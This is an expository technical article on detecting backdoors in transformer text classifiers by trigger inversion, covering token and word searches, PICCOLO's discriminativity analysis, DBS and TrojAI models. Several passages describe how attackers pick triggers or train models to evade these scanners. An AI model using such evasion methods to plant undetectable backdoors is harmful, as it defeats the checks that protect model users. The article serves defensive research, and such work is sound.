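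Longer strings did not solve the problem. The trigger had a margin of −0.9883, which is close to perfect, but it ranked 1,892nd among triples. The best triple, "rolls deeply eficient", had a margin of −0.9990. In a clean version of the same model, the best triple reached −0.9967. The lowest margin is almost the same with and without a backdoor, so no threshold on it can reliably tell the two models apart. Among single tokens in the backdoored model, the lowest margin was even for the wrong label, because "bland" turned positive reviews negative more strongly than "Effective" turned negative reviews positive.

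Another reason to exclude such words, according to Li and colleagues, is that an attacker has little use for them. The word "magnificent" in a scathing review is easy to notice, and a filter that looks for odd words can catch it. Users also expect "magnificent" to make a model's prediction more positive.

The simplest remedy is a list of forbidden tokens. Wallace and colleagues used a published list of sentiment words to keep their search from returning answers like "amazing". Many tasks have no such list, so in the 2025 paper Li and colleagues used the original language model, before any training on reviews, to classify each token on its own. They excluded tokens with a probability above 0.8 for "positive" or above 0.65 for "negative", which removed about 3,000 tokens in each case.

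The right threshold is hard to find. Lowering the threshold for "positive" from 0.8 to 0.65 would remove 10,148 tokens, about a third of the vocabulary, and perhaps part of the trigger. Some unwanted tokens still passed the filter, including several Romanian words with a positive meaning and "eficiency", a piece the tokeniser produces when it splits "deficiency". The piece looks like a misspelling of "efficiency", and the model classifies it as positive.

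A tester who has only the suspect model faces another problem, because the backdoor affects how the model classifies single tokens. The backdoored Flan-T5-small assigned "positive" a probability of at least 0.98 when the input was "seriously" alone. A list made with this model would probably exclude the token the tester is looking for.

### Penalising the direction of the target class

The 2025 search penalizes candidate strings for resembling the target class, rather than forbidding tokens outright. It compares the model's internal activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces for a text, for a candidate string with those for clean texts of the target class. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two sets of numbers, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A string whose activations are similar to those of a typical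 positive review gets a high penalty.

With this penalty and the list of forbidden tokens, "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. In one model, the full trigger ranked first among the triples, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". In another, it ranked second, behind "Overall some treat".

The 2026 paper replaces this penalty with class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), a technique that members of the same team had developed for image classifiers. CSO is based on the observation that both the trigger and the ordinary features of the target class can push a text towards a backdoor's target label, while only ordinary class features can push it towards any other label. If the search suppresses those features, strings for the other labels should lose most of their effect, but the trigger should remain effective.

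To apply this to text, Li and colleagues look at how an insertion moves a text within the model. Let φ(x) be the activations for a clean text x from another class, φ(x + z) those for the same text with the string z added, and φ(x′) those for a clean text x′ from the target class. The penalty C_t(z) is the average cosine between two directions:

φ(x + z) − φ(x) and φ(x′) − φ(x)

The two directions are the one in which z moves the text and the one from the text to the target class. A string gets a high penalty if it makes a negative review resemble a positive one.

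Suppose each text's activations are just two numbers, (1, 4) for the negative review and (5, 4) for a positive one. The direction to the target class is then (4, 0). If "magnificent" moves the negative review to (3, 4), the shift is (2, 0), which points the same way, so the cosine is 1 and the word is penalised. If the trigger moves the review to (1, 7), the shift is (0, 3), which is at right angles to that direction, so the cosine is 0 and there is no penalty.

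Li and colleagues also tested a simpler version, closer to the one for images, that compares the shift with φ(x′). In the example, φ(x′) has the direction (5, 4), and the cosines become 0.78 for "magnificent" and 0.62 for the trigger. The penalty then hardly distinguishes them, because it also counts what positive and negative reviews have in common. This version was much less effective in the experiments.

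The search minimises M_t(z) + λC_t(z), where λ is now the weight of the penalty and not a temperature. With λ = 50, the ranking of single tokens in the backdoored Flan-T5-small changed as follows:

| Token | Margin | Penalty | Rank by margin | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 3 | 4,350 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 5 | 724 |
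| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

The margin ranges from −1 to 1, so at this weight a difference of 0.04 in the penalty outweighs the margin's whole range. The order of single tokens therefore depends mostly on the penalty. The published ranks don't quite match the published values, since "infectious" has a higher total than "MUST" and should rank below it. For this reason, only the large movements in the table are worth relying on.

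The penalty helps choose the string, but the detector uses only the margin to decide whether to flag the model. It averages the margins of the five best strings for each label. If there are fewer than five labels, it flags the model when the strongest average is below −0.9. With five or more, it fits a distribution to the other labels' averages and estimates the probability that the strongest would arise by chance. With seven labels, the strongest average must be more extreme than about 99.1% of that distribution to be significant at the 5% level.

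### Tuning the penalty and getting round it

The tester has to choose λ and the layer from which to take the activations, without a second model known to be clean. Li and colleagues plant their own backdoor, with the trigger "nb cf", in ten copies of the suspect model and train ten more copies only on clean texts. They pick the layer in which "nb cf" points most clearly away from the target class, and then the λ that finds the most planted backdoors while flagging fewer than a tenth of the copies trained only on clean texts.

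If the suspect model has a backdoor, the copies trained on clean texts may still have it. When a detector correctly finds the backdoor in one of these copies, this procedure counts the result as a false alarm, which may lead the tester to choose a less sensitive setting.

Li and colleagues also offer a faster variant, which took 20 minutes compared with 1,400 for the token search. It adds freely adjustable embeddings one at a time instead of tokens, with the same margin and penalty. These embeddings, again, may not match any real token, so the variant can report a backdoor and its target label but can't recover the trigger as a string. It was slightly worse than the token search at detection, and Li and colleagues suspect this is because its embeddings aren't tied to real tokens.

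An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger from the words it suppresses. Li and colleagues tried this with two triggers, using ten models for each. The token search found the backdoor in all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but in none of those with "fabulous magnificent". In the undetected models, the backdoor had spread to other words of praise. Twenty such words, including "outstanding" and "excellent", had a median ASR of 0.42, compared with 0.13 in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". ONION, the filter that removes odd words from incoming texts, also removed both words of "fabulous magnificent". An attacker can therefore get past the penalty, but only with a trigger that is easier to notice in use.

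## Searching over words

A token search chooses "im", "men" and "sity" separately. PICCOLO, the scanner by Liu and colleagues, searches over whole words, so it can only select the three pieces together, as "immensity". It takes a model, a few clean texts and a candidate target label, and produces a list of words that may belong to the trigger. It then tests whether adding these words to the clean texts changes the model's predictions to the target label. If not, it checks whether the model's output depends unusually strongly on any of the words, because a search seldom recovers a long trigger in full.

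### From a word to its tokens

PICCOLO represents an unknown word by a word vector x, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each of the roughly 7,000 words in its dictionary. The weights should add up to 1, like probabilities. A known word has a one-hot vector. For example, "way" is word number 6746, so its vector has a 1 in that place and zeros elsewhere.

The transformer needs token embeddings, so PICCOLO adds a fixed table that lists the tokens of each word. The longest split in the dictionary is seven tokens, and every word therefore gets seven slots. PICCOLO fills the slots that a shorter word doesn't need with PAD, a filler token that has no meaning:

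| Word | Slots 1 to 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 | Slot 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| way | PAD | PAD | PAD | way |
| judgements | PAD | PAD | judgement | s |
| immensity | PAD | im | men | sity |

PICCOLO builds this table from the classifier's own tokeniser, so a model with a different tokeniser needs a new table, but the table needs no training. Call it M_w2t (word to token), and call the model's embedding table M_t2e (token to embedding). Each slot in M_w2t holds a one-hot vector over the token vocabulary. The embeddings of a word are then

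e = x × M_w2t × M_t2e

For a known word, the first multiplication picks out the word's seven tokens and the second picks out their embeddings. For an unknown word, each slot holds a weighted average. If E(k) is the embedding of token k, and a_j(i) is the token that word i has in slot j, the content of slot j is

e_j = Σ_i x_i · E(a_j(i))

where the sum runs over the dictionary. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for "immensity", 0.3 for "judgements" and 0.2 for "way". Slot 7 then holds half the embedding of "sity", plus 0.3 of "s" and 0.2 of "way". Slot 6 holds 0.5 of "men", 0.3 of "judgement" and 0.2 of PAD, while slot 5 is half "im" and half PAD.

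These slots still hold mixtures that no text can produce, so turning a mixture back into a string is as hard in a word search as in a token search. But when the weights become one-hot, the result is always a dictionary word, so the seven slots can't end up with pieces of seven different words.

### Is the padding harmless?

Liu and colleagues say the rewritten model is equivalent to the original, assuming that PAD tokens don't affect its behaviour. If the assumption holds, the two are equivalent because multiplying a one-hot vector by a table gives the same row as a lookup would. They don't prove the assumption, and say only that the padding should disturb the sentence very little.

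Software normally hides PAD tokens with an attention mask, which makes the attention mechanism skip their positions. This is easy for a known word, where each slot is either PAD or a real token. In an unknown word, a slot can be half PAD and half "im", but an ordinary mask can only include or exclude the whole position. Also, if padding counts as ordinary input, inserting "way" moves the words after it by seven places instead of one, so the model adds different position information to them.

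Whether this matters probably depends on the model. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) includes a lemma that unmasked PAD tokens barely change the attention mechanism's output if there are few of them or if they get low attention scores. But in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) found that putting four or more unmasked PAD tokens in front of the prompt sharply lowered the quality of answers from two Llama-2 models and one small Qwen model, while the Gemma models held up well. These are chat models, which write text instead of classifying it, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is still a reason for caution because a one-token word in PICCOLO's encoding comes with six PAD tokens.

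Padding may distort which words the search suggests. A tester can check the suggested words by inserting them into the clean texts as ordinary text, without padding or mixtures, and measuring their attack success rate (ASR) on the original model. A misleading suggestion will usually have a low ASR. The greater danger is that padding pushes a trigger word so far down the list that nobody tests it.

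### One gradient for the whole word

The encoding changes what the search can adjust. In a token search, such as the adapted version of GBDA, each slot has its own weights. If ∇_j L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding in slot j, the gradient for token k in that slot is

∇_j L · E(k)

In PICCOLO, the weight x_i appears in all seven slots at once, each time multiplied by the embedding of the token that word i has there. The chain rule therefore gives

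∂L/∂x_i = Σ_j ∇_j L · E(a_j(i))

Each term in this sum is the value a token search would compute for one token in one slot, so the gradient for a word is the total of these values over its tokens, including PAD. When the search raises the weight of "immensity", it adds the same amount to the weights of "im" in slot 5, "men" in slot 6 and "sity" in slot 7.

The invented values below show how this can change the result. Each value is the change in the loss per unit of weight, so the most negative is best. For simplicity, words have only three slots.

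| Token | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| im | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| men | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| sity | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| ob | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| way | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| PAD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A token search would favour "ob" in every slot, because −4 is the lowest value in each column. A word search adds up the values for each word in the dictionary:

| Word | Tokens | Sum |
|---|---|---|
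| immensity | im, men, sity | −3 − 3 − 3 = −9 |
| oblong | PAD, ob, long | 0 − 4 + 1 = −3 |
| way | PAD, PAD, way | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |

"Immensity" has clearly the lowest sum of the words, although none of its tokens is the best in its slot. The string "ob ob ob" has a lower sum of −12, but the word search can't move towards it because no dictionary word consists of those pieces. The sum is also only an estimate that holds for small changes in the weights, so "ob ob ob" might not work at all if someone inserted it.

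Padding can change the ranking in the same table. If PAD had a value of −4 in the first two slots, "way" would have a sum of −10 and overtake "immensity". Short words have more PAD tokens than long ones, so any effect of PAD on the loss favours either short words or long ones.

The tokens of a word can have different total weights, because several words can share a token in the same slot. If another word also has "im" in slot 5, that word's weight is added to "im" as well. The total weight of "im" can then be larger than that of "sity", even though the search never adjusts either token separately.

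### How much smaller the search becomes

A dictionary of about 7,000 words gives about 7,000 possible one-word insertions. A token search over three positions has 2.8 × 10^13 possible strings, about four billion times as many. The token search needs all three positions to produce a single word like "immensity", whereas PICCOLO covers even a seven-token word with one word vector.

At the earlier rate of a thousand strings a second, a tester could try all 7,000 words in the dictionary in seven seconds, so finding a one-word trigger among them doesn't require gradients. Trying all 49 million ordered pairs would take about 14 hours. The trigger in model 22 from TrojAI's round 6 is seven words long, and there are about 8 × 10^26 sequences of that length. Gradients become valuable for these longer triggers. Liu and colleagues report an average of 279 to 513 seconds to scan a sentiment model, depending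 on its architecture.

The drawback of the smaller search is that PICCOLO depends on its word list. Li and colleagues, for example, could not test it on the trigger "mb" because the list doesn't contain it.

Some TrojAI triggers work only in one half of a text, so PICCOLO runs the optimisation twice, once with the unknown word inserted at the beginning and once with it at the end. Liu and colleagues also tried random positions within the first and last quarters, and within the two halves. Detection accuracy on the round 6 test models stayed between 0.875 and 0.917 across these settings, so the exact position seems to matter little as long as the search covers both halves.

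### Keeping the weights in range

The weights of a word vector have to stay between 0 and 1. PICCOLO ensures this by adjusting an unrestricted number z for each word and computing the weight as

x_i = (tanh(z_i) + 1) / 2

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. A z of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, a z of 2 gives about 0.98, and a z of −2 gives about 0.02.

Because this formula uses tanh, each word's weight can rise or fall independently of the rest. Softmax instead makes the weights add up to 1, so one word can gain weight only if others lose it. Liu and colleagues found this too restrictive, because it prevented words in the real trigger from reaching high weights.

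But if the total rises too far above 1, the model receives embeddings that are too large. Suppose four words have weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and all other words have a weight of 0. The total is 2.0, so a slot in which all four words have PAD would hold twice the embedding of PAD. No text produces such an input, and the model's response to it may have little to do with the backdoor.

PICCOLO therefore normalises the weights by dividing them by their total. It does this only every 30 epochs (passes over the clean texts), so three times in 100 epochs. In the example, the weights become 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Normalising returns the embeddings to a realistic size before the search continues. It keeps the words in the same order, so it doesn't itself bring a trigger word to the top.

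Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of normalising less often with model 47 from round 6, whose trigger is "supposing knowingly screaming immune fixer stances". The word "immune" stood out when they normalised the weights every 30 epochs, but not when they did so every epoch. They describe the method and its settings as empirical choices, and their ablation, a test that removes one part at a time, supports the 30-epoch interval. The interval is a compromise between letting the words' weights grow and keeping the inputs realistic, and it has no mathematical derivation.

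### What the loss rewards

PICCOLO adjusts the word vectors to minimise a loss with four terms. The main term, with a weight of 1, is the cross-entropy loss for the candidate target label.

A second term, with a weight of 0.2, uses the CLS embedding, the model's summary of the whole text. Some of the embedding's 768 dimensions affect the classifier's decision much more than others. According to the explanation accompanying the formula, the term is meant to favour insertions that produce large values in those important dimensions. But the published formula adds the term to a loss that the search minimises, which would push the values down, so the term needs the opposite sign to serve its stated purpose.

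The third term limits the number of words with high weights, so that the search ends with a few clear candidates. When too many weights exceed 0.5, it penalises the sum of the weights, with a factor of 0.1. The stated aim is to leave a single weight above 0.5, but the formula switches the penalty off once only two remain above it. The penalty matters only between normalisations, because immediately after each one the weights add up to 1 and at most one can exceed 0.5.

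The last term, with a weight of 0.5, is the optional penalty described earlier for insertions that also flip a clean model.

### Testing the words it finds

At the end of the search, PICCOLO takes the words with the highest weights. The published version inverts two word vectors. It takes the top 10 words from each for DistilBERT (20 in total) and the top 20 from each for GPT (40 in total). *CLIBE* (2024), a paper on another backdoor detector, describes the same procedure for the 20 words.

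PICCOLO then measures the ASR of each single word and each pair. Ignoring word order, 20 words give 210 strings to test (20 single words and 190 pairs), and 40 words give 820. If any string has an ASR above 0.9, PICCOLO declares the model backdoored. With 20 clean texts, at least 19 have to flip, since 18 would give exactly 0.9.

The high threshold allows for words that sway a clean model to some extent. *CLIBE* reports that the words PICCOLO recovered from one clean model reached an ASR of 0.55. A tester who tries several hundred strings and keeps the best result should expect some successes by chance or through ordinary features of the task, so a threshold close to 0.55 would risk flagging clean models.

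The test works well when one or two words are enough to activate the backdoor. They are not enough in model 22, whose trigger is "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". The three words "discern belief commentator" activate the backdoor together, but PICCOLO ranked "commentator" only 330th in the word vector. To be sure of including it, a tester would have to try every combination of three words from the top 330, which is about 5.9 million combinations, or 35.6 million if the order matters.

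A beam search would need far fewer tests, but Liu and colleagues found that it misses the combination because "discern" doesn't have the highest ASR by itself. Greedy token searches have the same weakness.

### Looking for words that matter to the classifier

When no word or pair passes the ASR test, PICCOLO uses what Liu and colleagues call word discriminativity analysis. A model may have learned to react to "belief" as part of its trigger even if "belief" alone flips hardly any texts. So PICCOLO examines how the CLS embedding encodes the presence of each candidate word and how much the classifier relies on the same parts of the embedding.

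For the first, PICCOLO inserts the word into half of a set of sentences. It collects the suspect model's CLS embeddings for all the sentences and trains a linear probe to tell the two halves apart. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Its 768 weights, written θ, describe how the model encodes the presence of the word. For instance, if the word typically raises the tenth number in the embedding, the tenth weight will tend to be positive. The sentences need no sentiment labels, because the tester knows which ones contain the inserted word.

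For the second, PICCOLO measures how much each dimension of the CLS embedding can affect the decision. It draws random embeddings, taking each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. In each embedding, it varies one dimension over five values, from the lowest to the highest that the dimension reaches on natural sentences, and keeps the others fixed. For each value, PICCOLO computes the target label's score minus the score of the label the classifier originally gave. If this difference ranges from 0 to 5, the dimension's importance for that embedding is 5. The dimension's overall importance, I_i, is the average over all the random embeddings.

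This requires many evaluations, 5 × 768 = 3,840 for each random embedding, but only of the small network on top of the transformer. PICCOLO then multiplies each probe weight by the corresponding importance and adds up the products:

d = Σ_i θ_i · I_i

If d is above 170 for any candidate word, PICCOLO declares the model backdoored.

In model 22, the most likely trigger word is "belief", and its dot product d is 193. PICCOLO therefore detects the backdoor even though it has recovered only part of the trigger. In model 35, a clean model from the same round, the most likely word is "ignite", and the highest d for any label is 119. Liu and colleagues plot the values for 12 backdoored and 12 clean DistilBERT models from the round 6 training set, and the two groups are clearly separate.

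### What the dot product misses

The importance of a dimension is the difference between a maximum and a minimum, so it is never negative. It measures how strongly the dimension can move the decision, but not whether raising the dimension's value favours the target label or the other one.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose the CLS embedding has only two numbers, c₁ and c₂, both between −1 and 1, and the target label's score exceeds the other label's score by 3c₁ − 2c₂. Varying c₁ across its range changes this difference by 6, and varying c₂ changes it by 4, so the importances are 6 and 4. Now compare two words with different probe weights:

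| Probe weights | With the classifier's weights (3, −2) | With the importances (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Word A: (1, −1) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Word B: (1, 1) | 3 − 2 = 1 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

The classifier's weights match word A much better, because both of the changes that indicate its presence favour the target label, while the changes for word B nearly cancel out. Yet the dot product with the importances is five times as high for word B. PICCOLO's general definition of discriminativity compares the probe with the weights of a linear approximation to the classifier, as in the middle column, but the scanner uses the importances. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other ways to approximate the classifier. The separation between their 24 models suggests that the scanner's measure often works in practice, but the measure doesn't follow from the definition.

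The random embeddings are also an approximation. They need not correspond to any sentence, as Liu and colleagues note, so the importances partly reflect how the classifier responds to inputs it never receives.

The threshold of 170 also depends on the scale of the classifier's output scores. If someone doubled all of those scores, every text would keep its label, but the importances would double as well, and the clean model's value of 119 would become 238, well above the threshold. The probe weights have a similar problem, since their size depends on how the tester trains the probe. A tester who applies PICCOLO to a new kind of model should therefore check the threshold on models known to be clean.

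Liu and colleagues say they chose the threshold empirically, and suggest thinking of it as the largest dot product between any word and any clean classifier. Nobody can check every clean classifier, so in practice the threshold comes from a sample. PICCOLO computes at least 40 dot products for a DistilBERT sentiment model (20 words for each of two labels), and one value above the threshold is enough for a false alarm. *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds chosen by experience as a common weakness of trigger inversion. The paper objects mainly to thresholds on the loss, because a clean model can reach a loss similar to a backdoored model's. PICCOLO applies its thresholds to the ASR and the dot product instead, but these thresholds were also chosen by experience.

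### The hypotheses behind the analysis

The discriminativity analysis depends on two hypotheses. The first is that a linear probe can predict from the CLS embedding whether any given word is in the text. Liu and colleagues tested this on a pre-trained BERT model with 500 random words. For each word, they took 2,000 Amazon reviews with the word inserted at random positions and 2,000 without it. They trained the probe on 3,600 of these texts and tested it on the other 400. The average accuracy was above 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and a GPT model gave similar results. This is good evidence, but they call the claim a hypothesis and say a theoretical proof may not be feasible.

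BERT encodes the presence of almost any word, so finding that a word is encoded doesn't indicate a backdoor. The second hypothesis therefore concerns how the classifier uses this information. An attacker trains the model to tell texts with the trigger from texts without it, and the probe learns to do the same for a single word. If the word belongs to the trigger, the two sets of training data are similar, so Liu and colleagues expect the backdoored classifier and the probe to learn similar weights.

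This is plausible, but the differences between the two sets can matter. The attacker's texts contain the whole trigger, and the classifier may learn to respond only to the full combination, which the SOS attack encourages. A single word from the trigger would then predict the target label poorly, so the classifier would be less likely to rely on it.

Clean classifiers can also rely heavily on single words such as "delicious", so the dot product may be high without any backdoor. The clean-model term in PICCOLO's loss can keep some of these words off the candidate list, but the dot product can't distinguish a planted association from one that the model learned from ordinary reviews.

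A high dot product is weaker evidence than a high ASR because it shows only that a word's presence affects parts of the CLS embedding to which the classifier is sensitive. Liu and colleagues note that this need not cause a misclassification, since a transformer also takes the context into account. A high ASR shows that a particular string changes the label on nearly all the clean texts, and anyone can repeat the test.

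### Training a model to evade the analysis

An attacker who knows how PICCOLO works can try to keep the dot product low. Liu and colleagues simulated this by training the probe for the trigger in advance and adding the probe's dot product with the importances to the attacker's training loss. Training then lowers the dot product while planting the backdoor. They tested three types of trigger and three strengths of this extra term, with ten backdoored models for each combination.

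| Trigger | Average ASR, from weakest to strongest term | Share of models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Character | 0.87, 0.76, 0.46 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 |
| Word | 0.83, 0.77, 0.62 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 |
| Phrase | 0.83, 0.76, 0.67 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 |

The attack lowered detection only slightly, except where it also made the character trigger fail more than half the time. The average ASR in every row is below 0.9, so even the exact planted trigger would often fall short of PICCOLO's ASR threshold. Many of the detections must have come from another word or pair with a higher ASR, or from the dot product.

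A second, more effective attack targets the search. During training, the attacker runs a version of the inversion and penalises the model if the trigger words get high weights in the word vector. For phrase triggers, PICCOLO missed two of ten models at an average ASR of 0.81, and three of ten at 0.69. For character triggers, it missed four of ten models, but only when the ASR fell to 0.63.

Liu and colleagues point out that evasion makes the backdoor less reliable, and they don't regard the weakest cases as effective attacks. Whether an attack is effective depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs to get a single message past a filter, and can try several times, may be content with a trigger that works in two out of three texts. Each group had only ten models, so one detection changes the rate by 0.1, and the results indicate a tendency more than a precise rate. All the models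 in these tests were backdoored, so the tests also don't show whether a tester could lower PICCOLO's thresholds to catch such attacks without flagging more clean models.

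## Why a token search can end near the trigger and miss it

Model 231 in TrojAI's round 6 has a backdoor with the trigger "immensity", which the model's tokeniser splits into "im", "men" and "sity". Liu and colleagues searched this model with their adapted version of GBDA, the token search that optimises a probability distribution over strings. They gave the search three adjacent positions, one for each token in the trigger. It returned "im", "van" and "duty". This string has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.7, compared with 1.0 for "immensity".

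Liu and colleagues then tested the combinations of the top ten tokens from each position, but none had an ASR above 0.7. The planted trigger would have scored 1.0, so it can't have been among them. Since "im" was a top token, "men" or "sity" (or both) must have ranked outside the top ten at its position, which means the search lost part of the trigger before its weights were converted to text.

The weights at each stage of the search show how this happened. They were similar at all three positions, and the tokens "im", "van" and "duty" had the largest weights at each one. When Liu and colleagues ran the word search on the same model, the weight of "im" rose at one position, "men" at the next and "sity" at the one after that, all at the same pace.

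How close the string "im van duty" is to the trigger "immensity" depends on the measure. Without its spaces, the string has the same letter as the trigger in five of nine places, but this may well be a coincidence, because the classifier receives token numbers rather than letters. When the embeddings are compared, one of the three tokens is right, and it is unknown how close "van" is to "men" or "duty" is to "sity". The string flips 70% as many texts as the trigger does, and this effect is all that a tester who doesn't know the trigger can measure.

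An input can be very similar to one that changes the classifier's output and still have little or no effect. In model 231, "lankan" was the closest word to an embedding that flipped the label of every text, but the word had little effect. The SOS attack trains a model to ignore the trigger when one of its words is missing, even though the text is almost the same.

### Nothing holds the pieces of a word together

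Liu and colleagues say the search misses the trigger because it treats the positions independently, so no rule connects the weight of "men" in the second position to the weight of "im" in the first.

Suppose a search has narrowed the trigger down to two words, "immensity" and "unforgiven", and that the tokeniser splits the second word into "un", "for" and "given". Each word has half the weight. A word search then has two candidates. A token search has two candidates at each position, which gives eight strings:

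| First token | Second token | Third token | One of the two words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| im | men | sity | yes |
| im | men | given | no |
| im | for | sity | no |
| im | for | given | no |
| un | men | sity | no |
| un | men | given | no |
| un | for | sity | no |
| un | for | given | yes |

If the search draws a token at random for each position, it gets one of the two words only a quarter of the time. This share falls quickly as the words or the list get longer. Two seven-token words give 128 combinations, and ten three-token words give 1,000, of which ten are the original words.

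Apart from padding, the classifier receives the same input from both searches at this point, so the loss is also the same. In both searches, the first position is half "im" and half "un". From here, a word search can only raise the weights of "im", "men" and "sity" together, while a token search can raise the weight of "im" in the first position and "for" in the second.

A token search weights the tokens at each position independently, but it can still reach the trigger "immensity" by putting all the weight on "im", "men" and "sity" in the three positions. The classifier reads the positions together, so once "im" and "men" are in place, the gradient should favour "sity" in the third. The search is harder earlier on, when every position still holds a mixture of tokens and "sity" doesn't have "im" and "men" in front of it.

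This may also explain why the same tokens had the highest weights in all three positions. If the positions start with equal weights, they hold the same mixture and differ only in the position information that the model adds. Their gradients will then be similar, so the search will raise the weights of mostly the same tokens in each position.

The similar weights in model 231 were observed, but the claim that independence caused the miss is partly an inference. The word search's success on the same model supports that claim. However, switching to words both ties the tokens of a word together and limits the search to about 7,000 dictionary words, which rules out "im van duty". The same problem affects an ablation in which PICCOLO's accuracy on round 6 fell after Liu and colleagues replaced its word encoding with tokens. They attribute some of the new errors to the search getting stuck at a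 combination of tokens. Separating the two effects would require testing a token search that can use only the pieces of dictionary words but doesn't tie them together.

### The region of low loss around the trigger

A search over mixtures can also come close to the right token but give a different one when the mixture is converted to text. According to Shen and colleagues, a large area of mixtures around the trigger has a loss about as low as the trigger's. They call this area the optimal zone. At a high softmax temperature, the search may stop anywhere in it. Their method, Dynamic Bound-Scaling (DBS), lowers the temperature in stages.

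In an invented example of how the search can go wrong, the first two positions already hold "im" and "men", and the third holds a mixture of "sity" and "duty".

| Weight of "sity" | Weight of "duty" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 |

A search that starts close to "duty" moves towards "sity" as long as the loss falls. The loss stops falling when the weight on "sity" reaches 0.4, so the search stops there. "Duty" still has the larger weight, so a tester who picks the top token gets "duty", with a loss of 2.0. Testing the top two tokens would have recovered "sity". In a real search, the weight may be spread over thousands of tokens, and then even the top ten may not include the right one.

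"Duty" is a neighbour of "sity" here only because the two were in the same mixture. Any two tokens are the same distance apart (√2) as one-hot vectors, so the weights don't indicate which tokens resemble the trigger.

Shen and colleagues also describe false zones, where mixtures have a low loss but the real token in the middle has a high one. A search that ends in a false zone returns a token that may have nothing to do with the trigger. The mixture's loss is low in both kinds of zone, so the tester can't use it to tell them apart.

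There is good evidence that misleading mixtures exist, because the unconstrained search also reached very low losses on a clean model, which had no planted trigger. The evidence for a wide zone around the trigger is weaker. It rests mainly on a simplified picture of the loss and on the argument that training does not determine how a model behaves between tokens.

Results for the SOS attack offer some indirect support. Shen and colleagues say that the attack's extra training texts shrink the optimal zone, and DBS's detection accuracy was lower for SOS (0.875) than for Hidden Killer (0.95) or Combination Lock (1.00), with 40 models in each test. But the SOS models used a different set of film reviews, and nobody measured the zone directly.

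For model 231, Liu and colleagues give the ASR of the strings taken from GBDA's final mixture, but not of the mixture itself. Comparing the two would be useful, because if the mixture flipped every text, the conversion to text would have caused at least part of the failure.

### Parts of the trigger and similar tokens

Every poisoned text contains the whole trigger, so a model that responds to only part of it still gets a low training loss, unless the attacker adds counterexamples as SOS does. In many backdoored models, part of the trigger should therefore flip a good share of the texts. In model 22, for instance, three of the seven trigger words are enough. A trigger with one token changed can also work. When Li and colleagues searched for "Tell me seriously", the next-best strings in one model were "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously".

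Partial triggers can help a search progress, but they can also leave it stuck. Suppose four strings in model 231 had the following ASRs. Only the first and last values are real.

| String | ASR |
|---|---|
| im van duty | 0.7 |
| im men duty | 0.5 |
| im van sity | 0.5 |
| im men sity | 1.0 |

Changing either wrong token alone makes the result worse, so a search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements will stop at "im van duty". It would have to change both at once to reach the trigger. A search over mixtures can also stop there if the loss rises along every path from that string to the trigger.

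"Van" and "duty" may contribute to the trigger's effect along with "im", even though they look like filler. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports an experiment on garbled prompts that an optimiser produces to have the same effect on a language model as a given natural prompt. Some tokens in them seem related to the natural prompt and others look like noise. To find out whether the noise mattered, the experiment replaced one token at a time with the token for unknown words and measured how much the model's output changed. The change was generally larger for the garbled prompts than for the natural ones, so the tokens that looked like noise did affect the output.

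The result comes from prompts for a model that writes text, so it may not carry over to triggers for a classifier. But a tester can run the same check on a recovered string by removing each token in turn and measuring the ASR again. Without this check on "im van duty", we don't know how much of its effect comes from the piece it shares with "immensity".

The explanation from similar embeddings is also an inference here. A token with an embedding similar to the trigger's may produce part of the trigger's effect. This is plausible for "them" and "us" in place of "me", but there is no obvious reason for it to hold for "van" in place of "men".

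### Writing the tokens as text

A token search can return a sequence of tokens that the tokeniser would never produce from text, like "wa" and "y" in the earlier example. GPT-2's tokeniser is based on byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging frequent pairs of smaller pieces. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that such a tokeniser always splits the same text into the same tokens, but that many other token sequences spell the same text, and their number grows exponentially with the text's length. A nine-letter word like "immensity" has 2^8 = 256 possible splits if every piece is in the vocabulary. The split that the tokeniser produces is called the canonical split.

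Guo and colleagues saw this happen when they used GBDA for its original purpose, attacking ordinary texts. The search chose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokeniser split "juicy" into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens changed in this way, and the altered texts usually still fooled the classifier.

The rate may be higher in a search for a backdoor, where every token of the insertion is chosen by the search and GBDA's fluency term is of little use. Without that term, the attack on GPT-2 produced fragments such as "accessrage" and "doublearound", which join tokens in ways that are rare in normal text.

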